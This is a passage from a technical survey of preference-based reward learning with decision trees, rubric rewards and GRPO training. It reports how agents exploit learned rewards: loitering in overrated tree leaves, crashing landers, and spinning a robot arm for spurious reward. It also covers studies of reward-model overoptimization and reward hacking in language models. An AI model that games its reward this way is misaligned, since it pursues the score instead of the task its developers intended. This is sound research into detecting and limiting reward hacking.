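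The survey labels worked better on two other tasks. In Pendulum, the tree rewarded an upright position with a small angular velocity. In LunarLander, it rewarded being in a column above the landing pad. That column resembles the corridor, but gravity pulls the craft down toward the pad, which may be why the agents landed. On both tasks, these agents' final true reward was only slightly below that of agents trained with oracle labels. Before seeing any results, participants ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted where the method succeeded.

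### FoodLava with an oracle during training

In the successful online FoodLava run, the best leaf had edges at 7.95 and 8.06, which nearly matched the edges of the food. An oracle compared the agent's own trajectories in ten batches, one after every ten episodes. The batches grew from 5 comparisons to about 115 so that later trajectories were compared as often as earlier ones.

After the fourth batch, the program merged four leaves of the tree into one. Between the eighth and tenth batches, it split a leaf, merged the parts, and split the leaf again at a different threshold, which created the final food leaf. If an agent loiters short of the food during such a run, its trajectory enters the data, and labels on it help the program separate the approach from the food.

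The small remaining errors may come from equal credit, since a trajectory's timesteps just outside the food get the same share of its score as those inside. A lack of candidate thresholds is probably not the cause, because every recorded value was a candidate and a hundred trajectories of 200 timesteps contain 20,000 positions.

Bewley and Lecue chose this run at random from five. The agent still failed occasionally, when it got stuck in another leaf.

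### No splits on actions

None of the trees that Bewley and Lecue learned from people's labels split on an action, so every reward depended only on the state. The program could have split on engine thrust or steering just as easily as on position. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalizing from this, but note that it fits an earlier suggestion that people who teach machines focus on states.

The choice of tasks could also explain it. The hand-written rewards for FoodLava and RoboCar don't depend on the action, and the one for Pendulum gives the turning force a weight of only 0.001. The videos also showed where the vehicle went but not directly which controls the agent used. In a task where smooth control or fuel use matters, people might well produce labels that lead to splits on actions.

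### What people compare when the reward is constant

The learning procedure assumes that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a trajectory starts and where it leads. They describe preferences in terms of regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best possible. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a trajectory segment is

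V\*(start) − (rewards earned + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onward.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and two agents both start four steps away. After two steps, one is two steps from the goal and the other is six. Both have earned −2, so someone who compared only rewards would have no preference. But the first agent's regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second's is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Most people would probably prefer the first, as Knox and colleagues expect.

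Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money, then compared pairs of short drives. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They used three models to predict these preferences and measured each model's error.

| Model of preferences | Prediction error | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
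|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the errors into geometric averages. The regret model predicts better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. A more direct test grouped pairs by the difference between their totals. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

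If people prefer an agent that crosses a region of constant reward in the right direction, a tree learner that assumes they compare total rewards can fit this preference only by wrongly giving a higher reward to the places that agent visited. It may then add splits where the true reward has none. These splits can create rewards that increase step by step and guide the agent, but they can also reward it for waiting in one of the new regions.

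This also limits what can be concluded from testing a leaf by showing people two trajectories with the same leaf counts. If one trajectory ends in a better position, a preference between them does not prove that the leaf needs a split. The test is safest with complete episodes from the same starting state, because the two models then agree if outcomes are certain and nothing of value follows the episode.

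Bewley and Lecue showed people complete episodes, but the starting positions in FoodLava were random. A person might prefer an agent that started in the lava and escaped efficiently over one that started near the food and dawdled, even if the second collected more reward. Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that people may judge what an agent seems about to do, or nearly did, and call for a more realistic model of such judgments.

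### The aircraft comparison

Bewley and colleagues compared both splitting criteria with a neural network on the aircraft tasks. They ran each combination of task and reward model ten times, each time with 1,000 oracle labels on 200 flights. They measured the result with the oracle regret ratio:

The ratio is how much less true reward an agent earns when trained on the learned reward rather than the true reward, divided by how much more true reward an agent trained on the true reward earns than a random policy.

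A ratio of 0 means the learned reward was as good as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means the agent did no better than a random policy.

| Task | Result | Neural network | Tree, preference splits | Tree, variance splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Median | .000 | .120 | .284 |
| Follow | Best run | −.010 | .057 | .158 |
| Chase | Median | −.030 | .040 | .126 |
| Chase | Best run | −.051 | −.011 | .065 |
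| Land | Median | .014 | .050 | .062 |
| Land | Best run | −.030 | .011 | .010 |

The preference criterion gave a better median ratio than the variance criterion on all three tasks. It reduced the ratio by more than half on Follow and by about two thirds on Chase, but only by a fifth on Land, where the best runs of the two kinds of tree were nearly equal. The network had the best median on every task.

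A negative ratio means that agents did better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may give better guidance during the task. This is plausible because the planner looks only ten timesteps ahead, so a reward that reflects what is likely to happen after that can help it.

The ratios correspond to visible differences in flight. With the best variance-split tree for Follow, some flights never reached the other jet and others didn't level out properly. With the best preference-split tree, the jet made a single banked turn and then flew level, which looked almost the same as with the network. On Chase, the best variance-split tree seemed not to have learned the exact altitude limit, and agents that flew low often failed to close the distance.

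Bewley and Lecue's original 2022 method started each update from the existing tree, which Bewley and colleagues found could lock in poor early splits. They instead regrew the tree from a single leaf after every flight, under both criteria. The table therefore shows the effect of the criterion alone, and the original method might have done worse than the results in the last column.

When Bewley and colleagues added mistakes to the oracle's labels, performance didn't drop significantly until about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. This suggests that careless answers may do less damage than the systematic patterns Knox and colleagues describe, which more labels of the same kind would only reinforce.

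### Better predictions but worse policies

On Follow and Land, the preference-split trees predicted the direction of the labels more accurately than the networks did, but agents trained on the trees did worse than agents trained on the networks. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing preferences and training a good policy are different problems.

The trees had an advantage on this measure because their splits directly minimize the number of mispredicted labels, whereas the network minimizes an error that also depends on how confident each prediction is. Bewley and colleagues measured accuracy on the same labels they used to fit the models, so the accuracy partly reflects how closely each model fitted those labels.

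Ranking whole flights correctly also requires much less than rewarding every state correctly. In the following invented example, the true reward per timestep is minus the distance to the other jet, and each flight holds a constant distance. The tree splits at 40 and 100. The network has learned the correct slope but wrongly adds 10 for banking left, which only flight Q did.

| Flight | Distance | True reward | Tree | Network |
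|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38 | −38 | 3 | −38 |
| Q | 45 | −45 | 2 | −35 |
| S | 120 | −120 | 1 | −120 |

The tree predicts all three preferences correctly, while the network wrongly ranks Q above P. But an agent trained on the tree has no reason to come closer than 40 and may lose up to 40 per timestep. An agent trained on the network's reward closes the distance completely and banks left, without losing anything here.

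The true reward for Follow slopes in the same way, and the trees fell furthest behind the networks on that task. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and contains more sudden jumps. They say this needs further experiments, since there were only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

Finally, a preference label records which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Knox and colleagues prove that this can matter even with unlimited, error-free labels. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is 9, the safe one is. In both cases, a person who compares only the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. A reward function with the wrong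 prize can therefore predict every label correctly and still teach the agent the wrong action.

The same problem can arise when a tree ranks the leaves correctly but gets the differences between their rewards wrong. The agent may then avoid crossing a bad leaf when crossing is worthwhile, or cross it when it isn't.

### The Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues examined the best preference-split tree for Chase in detail. The true reward per timestep is

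R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if the altitude is below 50),

where the line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the agent's jet is pointing and the direction to the other jet. The 17-leaf tree uses all four of these features, broadly in the right way. Across the recorded timesteps, its reward has a correlation of 0.903 with the true reward, and agents trained on it did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

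Preference learning placed a split at the altitude limit of 50 because crossing that limit is penalized more heavily than almost any other mistake. A split there corrects many labels at once, even though only four of the 200 flights went that low.

The ideal distance of 20 is much harder to find. Below the tree's lowest distance threshold, 43.3, the true reward changes by at most about 23 per timestep. Holding a distance of 43 for a whole flight lowers the total reward by 460, less than five timesteps below the altitude limit would. Finding the ideal distance also takes more than one split, because the true reward falls on both sides of it. The labels needed to justify these splits have to come from pairs of flights that were already close to the other jet and similar in other respects. Bewley and colleagues, whose program compared each new flight with a few randomly chosen earlier ones,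 suggest that choosing the comparisons deliberately might find such details more efficiently.

The tree also tests features that the true reward doesn't depend on, such as the closing speed. It penalizes moving away from the other jet. This is a form of causal confusion, but probably a helpful one, because it gives an agent that is too far away a reason to turn around before it reaches the next distance threshold.

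Leaf 13 looks like a mistake. Its only timestep comes from the eighth-best flight in the data, at a moment when the other jet was more than 73 units away. A leaf with one timestep gets that flight's average score per timestep, so this leaf rewards a poor position as if it were typical of an excellent flight. Choosing splits by counting mispredicted preferences makes such leaves more likely, since moving one timestep into a leaf with a higher reward can raise a flight's total just enough to correct the prediction for a close comparison. A split that affects one timestep would gain little under the variance criterion. The mistake is easy to trace in the tree, though, because an engineer can see which flight and timestep produced the reward.

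Leaf 16 has the opposite problem. Most of its states are acceptable, but several have a very low true reward, and the leaf assigns the same reward to all of them. Bewley and colleagues think a better tree would split it again, perhaps at an altitude of 50. The tree already contains that threshold, but a test applies only within its own branch, so the program would have to find the threshold again from the smaller number of timesteps in leaf 16.

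## How many splits to allow

More splits make a tree's leaves smaller, which gives an agent less room inside each one. This makes the tree harder to exploit only if the splits fall where the agent will settle and each leaf still has enough data to support its reward.

### A position between 0 and 1

Suppose an agent can hold any position *x* from 0 to 1, and the true reward per timestep is *x*. The best it can do is stay at 1. A tree divides the range into *k* equal leaves and gives each leaf its correct average reward. The agent then settles in the top leaf, which starts at 1 − 1/*k*. In the worst case, it stops at the lower edge of that leaf and loses 1/*k* per timestep.

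Splits outside the top leaf do not change the reward of an agent that has settled in it. If the highest split is at 0.5, the top leaf covers the whole upper half of the range, however many leaves the tree has.

| Tree | Leaves | Best leaf | Worst-case loss per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal leaves | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal leaves | 10 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Equal leaves | 50 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.02 |
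| One split at 0.5, the rest below | 50 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| One split at 0.98 | 2 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.02 |

A single well-placed split reduces the loss here as much as 49 evenly spaced ones, because the size of the leaf where the agent settles determines the loss. The total number of leaves matters only if it affects that size.

An extra split can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose every state in leaf A has a true reward of 0.6. Leaf B contains ten equally common states, five with a true reward of 1 and five with a true reward of 0, so its average is 0.5. The agent prefers A and loses 0.4 per timestep. A new split then divides B into one part with all five good states and two bad ones, and another with the remaining three bad states. The first part averages 0.71, so the agent now prefers it to A, but it may settle in a bad state there and lose 1 per timestep. Every reward in the new tree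 is a correct average, and the tree fits the true reward better than before. One more split might remove the problem, but a size limit or a lack of data could prevent it.

FoodLava is a real example of badly placed splits. Four leaves can reproduce its true reward exactly, but the tree that Bewley and Lecue learned offline from an oracle had nine, and the region covered by its best leaf was still too tall.

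### Two runs with a smaller best leaf

Bewley and Lecue also trained agents online with labels from one person, in FoodLava and in the landing task LunarLander. In the first run of each task, the person labeled trajectories from the first 100 episodes, and the tree stayed fixed after that. The FoodLava tree's best leaf extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short of it. The LunarLander tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any vertical speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed.

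In both tasks, the agent soon earned a high learned reward, but its true reward gradually fell after the tree stopped changing. The flaws in the tree did more damage as the agent got better at pursuing the learned reward.

For the second runs, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of labels over a larger part of training. The best leaf in FoodLava became much smaller and lay inside the food, and the agent entered it reliably. The LunarLander tree now penalized descending faster than 0.55 units, which led to softer landings. The agent's true reward almost matched that of an agent trained on the hand-written reward.

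These runs fit the position example, since the agent stopped exploiting the FoodLava tree once the best leaf had shrunk to the right area. But there was only one run of each kind, and the later labels could have improved the tree in other ways.

### The cost of thin data

The position example used the correct average reward for each leaf. In a learned tree, these averages are estimated from samples, and more leaves mean fewer samples for each estimate.

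Suppose 1,000 samples are spread evenly over the leaves, and each sample measures its leaf's average reward with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The average of *n* samples then has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. With ten leaves, each leaf gets 100 samples and the standard error is 0.05, half the difference of 0.1 between the true rewards of neighboring leaves. With fifty leaves, each leaf gets 20 samples and the standard error is 0.11, more than five times the true difference of 0.02 between neighbors.

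The agent settles in the leaf with the highest estimate. The table shows the average result if the errors follow a bell curve and are independent between leaves.

| Leaves | Standard error | Difference between neighbors | Chance of settling in the truly best leaf | Average loss at the leaf's center | Average loss at its lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | Over 99% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
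| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 92% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 61% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 26% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 | Under 1% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With 50 leaves, the agent settles in an overrated leaf about three times out of four. That leaf typically has a learned reward of about 1.09, although no position has a true reward above 1. The agent searches for the highest estimate, so it tends to find the leaves with the largest overestimates.

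The damage is small, however, because an overrated leaf usually lies close to the best one. Even with 50 leaves, the average loss at the lower edge is smaller than with ten. Noise clearly outweighs the benefit of smaller leaves only when the tree is much larger.

The same errors would do more harm in some other tasks. If one of the 50 leaves had a true reward of 0.2 and the other 49 had 0, the errors would send the agent to a leaf whose true reward is 0 about two times out of three. Leaf 13 of the Chase tree is a real example of an overrated leaf, as its high reward is based on a single timestep.

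A learning algorithm also chooses its splits after seeing the data, so it can draw a boundary around a few lucky samples. The example uses fixed, equal leaves, which rule this out, so it makes large trees look safer than they are.

### A general guarantee

A limit on the error of the learned reward also limits the loss in any environment. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by at most *e* for every state and action. The discount weights over a policy's timesteps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its total learned reward, Ĵ, differs from its total true reward, J\*, by at most *e*/(1 − γ).

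Let π̂ be any policy that is optimal for the learned reward and π\* the policy that is optimal for the true one. Then

J\*(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − *e*/(1 − γ)

≥ Ĵ(π\*) − *e*/(1 − γ)

≥ J\*(π\*) − 2*e*/(1 − γ).

The first line uses the limit on the error for π̂. The second holds because no policy earns more learned reward than π̂, and the third uses the limit on the error for π\*. The worst-case loss is therefore at most 2*e*/(1 − γ).

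With *k* equal leaves in the position example, each leaf's reward is correct at its center and wrong by *e* = 1/(2*k*) at its edges. The guarantee limits the loss to 2*e* = 1/*k* per timestep. The worst-case loss equals this limit, so no stronger guarantee of this general form is possible.

The guarantee can also be far too pessimistic. The tree with one split at 0.98 gives a reward of 0.49 everywhere below the split, which is wrong by up to 0.49. The guarantee then allows a loss of 0.98 per timestep, although the actual worst-case loss is 0.02. Errors in the lower leaf do no harm unless they raise its reward above the upper leaf's.

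### Why many features weaken the guarantee

A small *e* requires small leaves everywhere, and the number of leaves this takes grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose the true reward is the average of *d* features, each of which ranges from 0 to 1. The best constant for a leaf is then wrong by half the average length of the leaf's sides. In a tree with *m* leaves, at least one leaf fills 1/*m* of the space or more, and the sides of a box that large have an average length of at least *m* to the power −1/*d*. This gives

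*e* ≥ ½ × *m*^(−1/*d*),

however cleverly the algorithm places the splits.

| Features that matter | Smallest possible *e* with 100 leaves | Leaves needed for *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 10³⁰ |

A tree with no splits has an *e* of 0.5, so a tree with 100 leaves does only slightly better if all 30 features matter equally. The true reward for Chase depends on only four features, but even four features would require thousands of leaves in this example.

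A tree can prevent exploitation without being accurate everywhere. A tree needs 30 splits, one per feature, to confine an agent to the corner where all 30 features are at least 0.9, which gives it 31 leaves. If the agent can reach that corner, its worst-case loss is 0.1 per timestep, the same as the guarantee gives for 10³⁰ leaves. However, the algorithm can place those 30 thresholds only if the labels include enough trajectories close to the corner.

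Another problem with the guarantee is that *e* is the largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Tests on held-out labels measure something closer to average accuracy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two can differ. A neural network trained on 52,326 comparisons in Reacher, a task in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target, predicted 96.6 percent of held-out preferences correctly. But agents trained on its reward succeeded only 10 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for agents trained on the true reward.

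The agents had learned to spin the arm very fast. The network gave them a total reward of about 45, compared with about 3 for the agents that usually reached the target. The network's training data included few states with the arm spinning that fast, so a large error there barely affected its accuracy on the labels.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of reward learning, makes the same point about learned rewards in general, which have to be reliable on the behavior that optimization will lead to as well as on the existing labels. For a tree, this means first checking the leaves with the highest rewards.

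### Pruning and the penalty on tree size

The aircraft experiments allowed up to 100 leaves, but the finished trees had about 20. After growing a tree, Bewley and colleagues remove splits one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the fewest mispredicted labels, until a single leaf remains. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, from which they pick the one with the lowest value of

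labeling error + 0.005 × number of leaves.

Their formula defines the labeling error as a count, but their plots show it as a fraction, with 0.5 for random guessing. If it were a count, the penalty for 200 leaves would only equal the penalty for one wrong label, so penalizing leaves would do little except break ties. If it is a fraction and there are 1,000 labels, a split has to correct more than five of them to be worth keeping.

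With only 100 labels, correcting a single one is enough to justify a split. The penalty is therefore least strict early in training, when the evidence for each split is weakest. Even so, trees grew slowly when splits were chosen by counting mispredicted preferences, while those split by variance usually grew fast at first, then leveled off or shrank. Bewley and colleagues take this as a sign that counting mispredictions is less prone to overfitting when labels are few.

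Pruning can shrink a tree even without a penalty, because a split's effect on the labels depends on which other splits are present. A split that helped when the algorithm added it may become useless once later splits are in place.

Bewley and Lecue's earlier method prunes in a similar way. It undoes the splits in reverse order and scores each smaller tree by its error in explaining the labels plus a penalty for each leaf. The nine-leaf FoodLava tree had the lowest score in its series.

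Both groups of researchers prune partly to keep the tree readable. Bewley and colleagues also prune because a smaller model is less likely to suffer from causal confusion, a finding they attribute to Tien and colleagues in the 2023 version of the aircraft study. The main text of Tien and colleagues' paper claims only that a larger reward model does not necessarily lead to a better policy. Tien and colleagues studied neural networks, whose capacity is not directly comparable to a tree's number of leaves.

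In another of their experiments, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Neither more data nor a larger network produced a successful policy, but performance rose sharply when they gave the network a feature recording whether the robot had just completed a scratch. A tree may likewise gain more from one good feature than from dozens of extra splits on poor ones.

Pruning does not directly protect against exploitation, because it keeps or removes a split based on how many labels the split corrects, regardless of where the agent will settle. If most of the recorded trajectories in the position example stayed below 0.5, splits in the lower half would correct many labels, while a split at 0.98 might correct only two or three. Pruning would remove the split at 0.98, even though it is the one that limits the loss.

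Bewley and Lecue favor high-scoring trajectories for comparison, which partly counteracts this by giving the algorithm more evidence for splits inside the best leaves. They explain that this preference also makes an agent less likely to stagnate at a mediocre level.

Bewley and colleagues chose the limit and the penalty through an informal search and do not claim that these values are optimal. They suggest that a separate penalty for each task might improve performance, but they did not test this.

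### Leaves with the same reward

A tree can also distinguish fewer cases than it has leaves, because two leaves with the same reward are equivalent for the agent. Kalra and Brown saw this in their digit grids, where each cell's true reward is the digit it shows.

The experiments compared two kinds of leaf. The reward at a preset leaf must come from a list of allowed values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reward at an adjustable leaf can be any value between a minimum and a maximum. The tree had four leaves for the small grid, which used the digits 0 to 3, and 16 for the large grid, which used the digits 0 to 9. The table shows the true reward that policies earned as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over 100 grids.

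| Reward used | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Preset leaves, hard output | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Preset leaves, soft output | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Adjustable leaves, hard output | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Adjustable leaves, soft output | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Random policy | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The list for the small grid contained exactly the four correct rewards, so a perfect tree was possible. But the preset leaves of the learned tree had hard outputs of only 0 or 3, and several attempts to make them specialize failed. With only two rewards for four digits, the tree had to give some different digits the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer the higher digit.

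With adjustable leaves, a tree of the same size came close to the true reward of each digit. Its first test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the other two tests split each pair. Making the leaves adjustable raised the result by 24 percentage points in the hard output.

The two grids do not show whether 16 leaves are better than four, because they also differ in size and in the number of digits. But the larger tree was much harder to read. Although Kalra and Brown could see some patterns in it, they could not tell exactly how it sorted the digits.

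### Leaves that no input reached

A tree may also have leaves that it never uses, like two of the four in Kalra and Brown's Breakout tree. Its first test divided the game states into two groups by the number of missing bricks, and the next test in each group sent every state left. With the hard output, the tree therefore behaved like one with a single split.

Kalra and Brown's method can produce a split with no data on one side because it fixes the shape of the tree in advance and adjusts all the tests together. The method of Bewley and colleagues never adds such a split, because the split would not correct any labels.

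The table compares average game scores over ten training runs, with and without the penalty that Kalra and Brown added to make each test divide the states evenly.

| Game and output | Mean without penalty | Mean with penalty | Interquartile mean without penalty | Interquartile mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, hard | 50.0 | 51.5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout, soft | 20.2 | 83.5 | 12.8 | 29.3 |
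| Beam Rider, hard | 189.4 | 107.6 | 64.1 | 7.6 |
| Beam Rider, soft | 237.2 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 30.2 |

This is one of the few comparisons in which the number of leaves in use probably changed while the task and the labels stayed the same. With the hard output, the score barely changed in Breakout and fell in Beam Rider. The penalty also moved the boundaries between the leaves, and scores varied widely between runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of leaves alone. Still, it is a reason not to expect a better agent just because a tree uses more of its leaves.

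### Evidence from reward models of different sizes

No study appears to have varied the number of leaves in a reward tree and directly measured how much agents exploit it. Bewley and colleagues varied the number and quality of labels and the number of trajectories, but kept the size limit and penalty fixed.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on language models that varied the size of neural reward models. These experiments usually use a large reward model as the true reward and train smaller ones on its preference labels. As a language model optimizes a smaller model's reward, its score from the large model typically rises at first and later falls, which is called overoptimization.

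*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted formulas to these curves. For reinforcement learning, the true score is

R(*d*) = *d* × (α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, as the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. The score peaks when log *d* = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the peak comes at a *d* of about 2.7, and all the gains are gone at about 7.4. With the language model and the amount of data held fixed, β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for other sizes.

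*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A single type of formula fits all three sizes, with and without noise in the preferences. The curves therefore have a similar shape, but the formula's constants can differ between sizes, so some sizes may be easier to exploit than others.

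*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some support for larger models. In its study of methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features, such as answer length, when they extrapolated beyond their data. A tree with few leaves could have a similar weakness, because it can test only a few features. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that evaluators with more capacity for reasoning are not necessarily more robust to overoptimization.

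None of these results transfers directly to trees, because a larger tree adds more regions of constant reward, not the more complicated slopes that a larger neural network can represent. The reward still doesn't determine how the agent behaves within each region.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because pruning already produces a series of trees of different sizes from the same labels. Researchers could train agents on trees with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 leaves from one series and compare the agents' true rewards. They would also need to record how much the true reward varies within the leaf where each agent settles, since this variation can differ greatly between two trees of the same size.

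## Hand-written rules and checklists for language models

Developers of language models also train with rewards that take only a few values. A language model receives a prompt, such as a medical question, and writes an answer piece by piece. The prompt corresponds to the starting state and the answer to the trajectory, but the reward is usually a single score for the finished answer. For a given prompt, all answers with the same score form a reward plateau.

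### From safety rules to weighted checklists

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach from OpenAI. The method breaks the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user". Rules then sort combinations of these statements into ranked classes. When the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks lowest.

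In one variant, the researchers set the rewards by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. This is a rule table, except that another language model grades each answer by giving every class a probability. The reward is therefore a weighted average over classes, much like the soft output of Kalra and Brown's trees.

The main version learns a weight for each of 18 to 23 features and adds the weighted sum to the score of a neural reward model for helpfulness. Two answers that satisfy the same rules can still earn different rewards, because the helpfulness model also scores qualities that the rules omit. In a human evaluation, the trained model avoided unsafe content 97 percent of the time and needless refusals 97 percent of the time. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content 100 percent of the time and needless refusals 85 percent of the time.

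In an early attempt, a reward model trained on human labels gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same reward as helpful answers, yet the language model trained with it refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labels each one by importance. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

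R = Σ *w*ₖ × *c*ₖ ÷ Σ *w*ₖ, with both sums over all criteria,

where *c*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is its weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Warnings about common mistakes have a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns this by avoiding the mistake. A pass-or-fail test, such as whether a math answer is correct, is a checklist with one criterion.

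In another version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to 31 percent compared with training on ratings without a checklist. But HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, so it may miss a decline in qualities that checklists tend to omit.

### 1,024 patterns and 11 scores

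Ten yes-or-no criteria can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of results. If the criteria have equal weights, these patterns produce only 11 scores.

| Criteria met | Patterns with that score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 each |
| 1 or 9 | 10 each |
| 2 or 8 | 45 each |
| 3 or 7 | 120 each |
| 4 or 6 | 210 each |
| 5 | 252 |

A medical answer that gives the right diagnosis with no explanation may therefore earn the same score of 5 as one that explains a wrong diagnosis well. *RISE-RL* (2026) points out that a single total score does not show which important criteria a model keeps missing.

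Unequal weights give some of these patterns different scores. With three essential criteria, three important ones, two optional ones and two warnings, the weights of Gunjal and colleagues produce 64 different scores for the 1,024 possible patterns. Some of the ties are questionable, since one important and one optional criterion together count as much as one essential criterion.

An answer earns full marks only by meeting every criterion, so only one pattern of met criteria gets the top score. Two answers that meet all ten criteria can still differ in length, tone, clarity and the truth of any claim that no criterion checks. A pass-or-fail test on the final result gives a sound argument and a lucky guess the same reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps for this reason.

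### Training on groups of answers

Most of the following studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. A judge or a program scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

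Suppose eight answers meet 8, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 of ten criteria. Each answer's credit is its score minus the average of 6, so the credits are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Every word of an answer receives that answer's credit, much as Bewley and Lecue divide a trajectory's score equally among its timesteps.

This can suppress a useful criterion. If the only answer that warns about a dangerous drug interaction is one of those that scored 5, training makes both the answer and its warning less likely. *CriPO* (2026) finds that such suppressed criteria are common enough to matter in practice. It also finds many criteria that no answer in the group meets, so they don't affect the update.

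GRPO normally also divides the credits by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If six of eight answers pass a test and two fail, each pass gets a credit of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. This division makes small differences count as much as large ones. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0.9, the eighth gets −2.65, the same credit it would get with a score of 0.

If all the scores are equal, every credit is zero and the prompt gives the model no direction, as in any leaf that an agent never leaves. With a pass rate of *p* and *n* independent answers, the probability of this is

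*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Equal scores with 8 answers | Equal scores with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 75% or 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

As a model masters a task, most of its training answers stop affecting the model. Doubling the group size helps a lot at a pass rate of 90 percent but little at 99 percent.

A checklist delays the problem of tied scores because it has more possible scores. If each answer has an independent 0.9 probability of meeting each of ten equally weighted criteria, eight answers all get the same score less than 0.1 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.99 per criterion, this rises to 45 percent. Real criteria are not independent, so ties can be more common.

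### Filtering out equal scores

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every prompt whose answers all pass or all fail, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. Adding the filter raised the score from 42 to 50 percent. They added the filter last, after several other changes, so the gain might be different without those changes.

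*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such gain with groups of eight. The filter improved the quantity that training optimizes but not task accuracy, and it required more computation. The paper suggests that the filter removes good answers and leaves worse ones to be compared with each other. This explanation does not fit DAPO's rule, which removes whole groups and leaves the comparisons within the remaining groups unchanged.

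The filter also affects which prompts a model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that the filter discards most very easy and very hard prompts, so training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but gives extra credit to correct answers on hard prompts.

Filtering avoids wasted updates but adds no information to the reward. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct but some are clear and others confusing, the filter discards the prompt, and the model doesn't learn from the difference in clarity.

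### Small differences and slow learning

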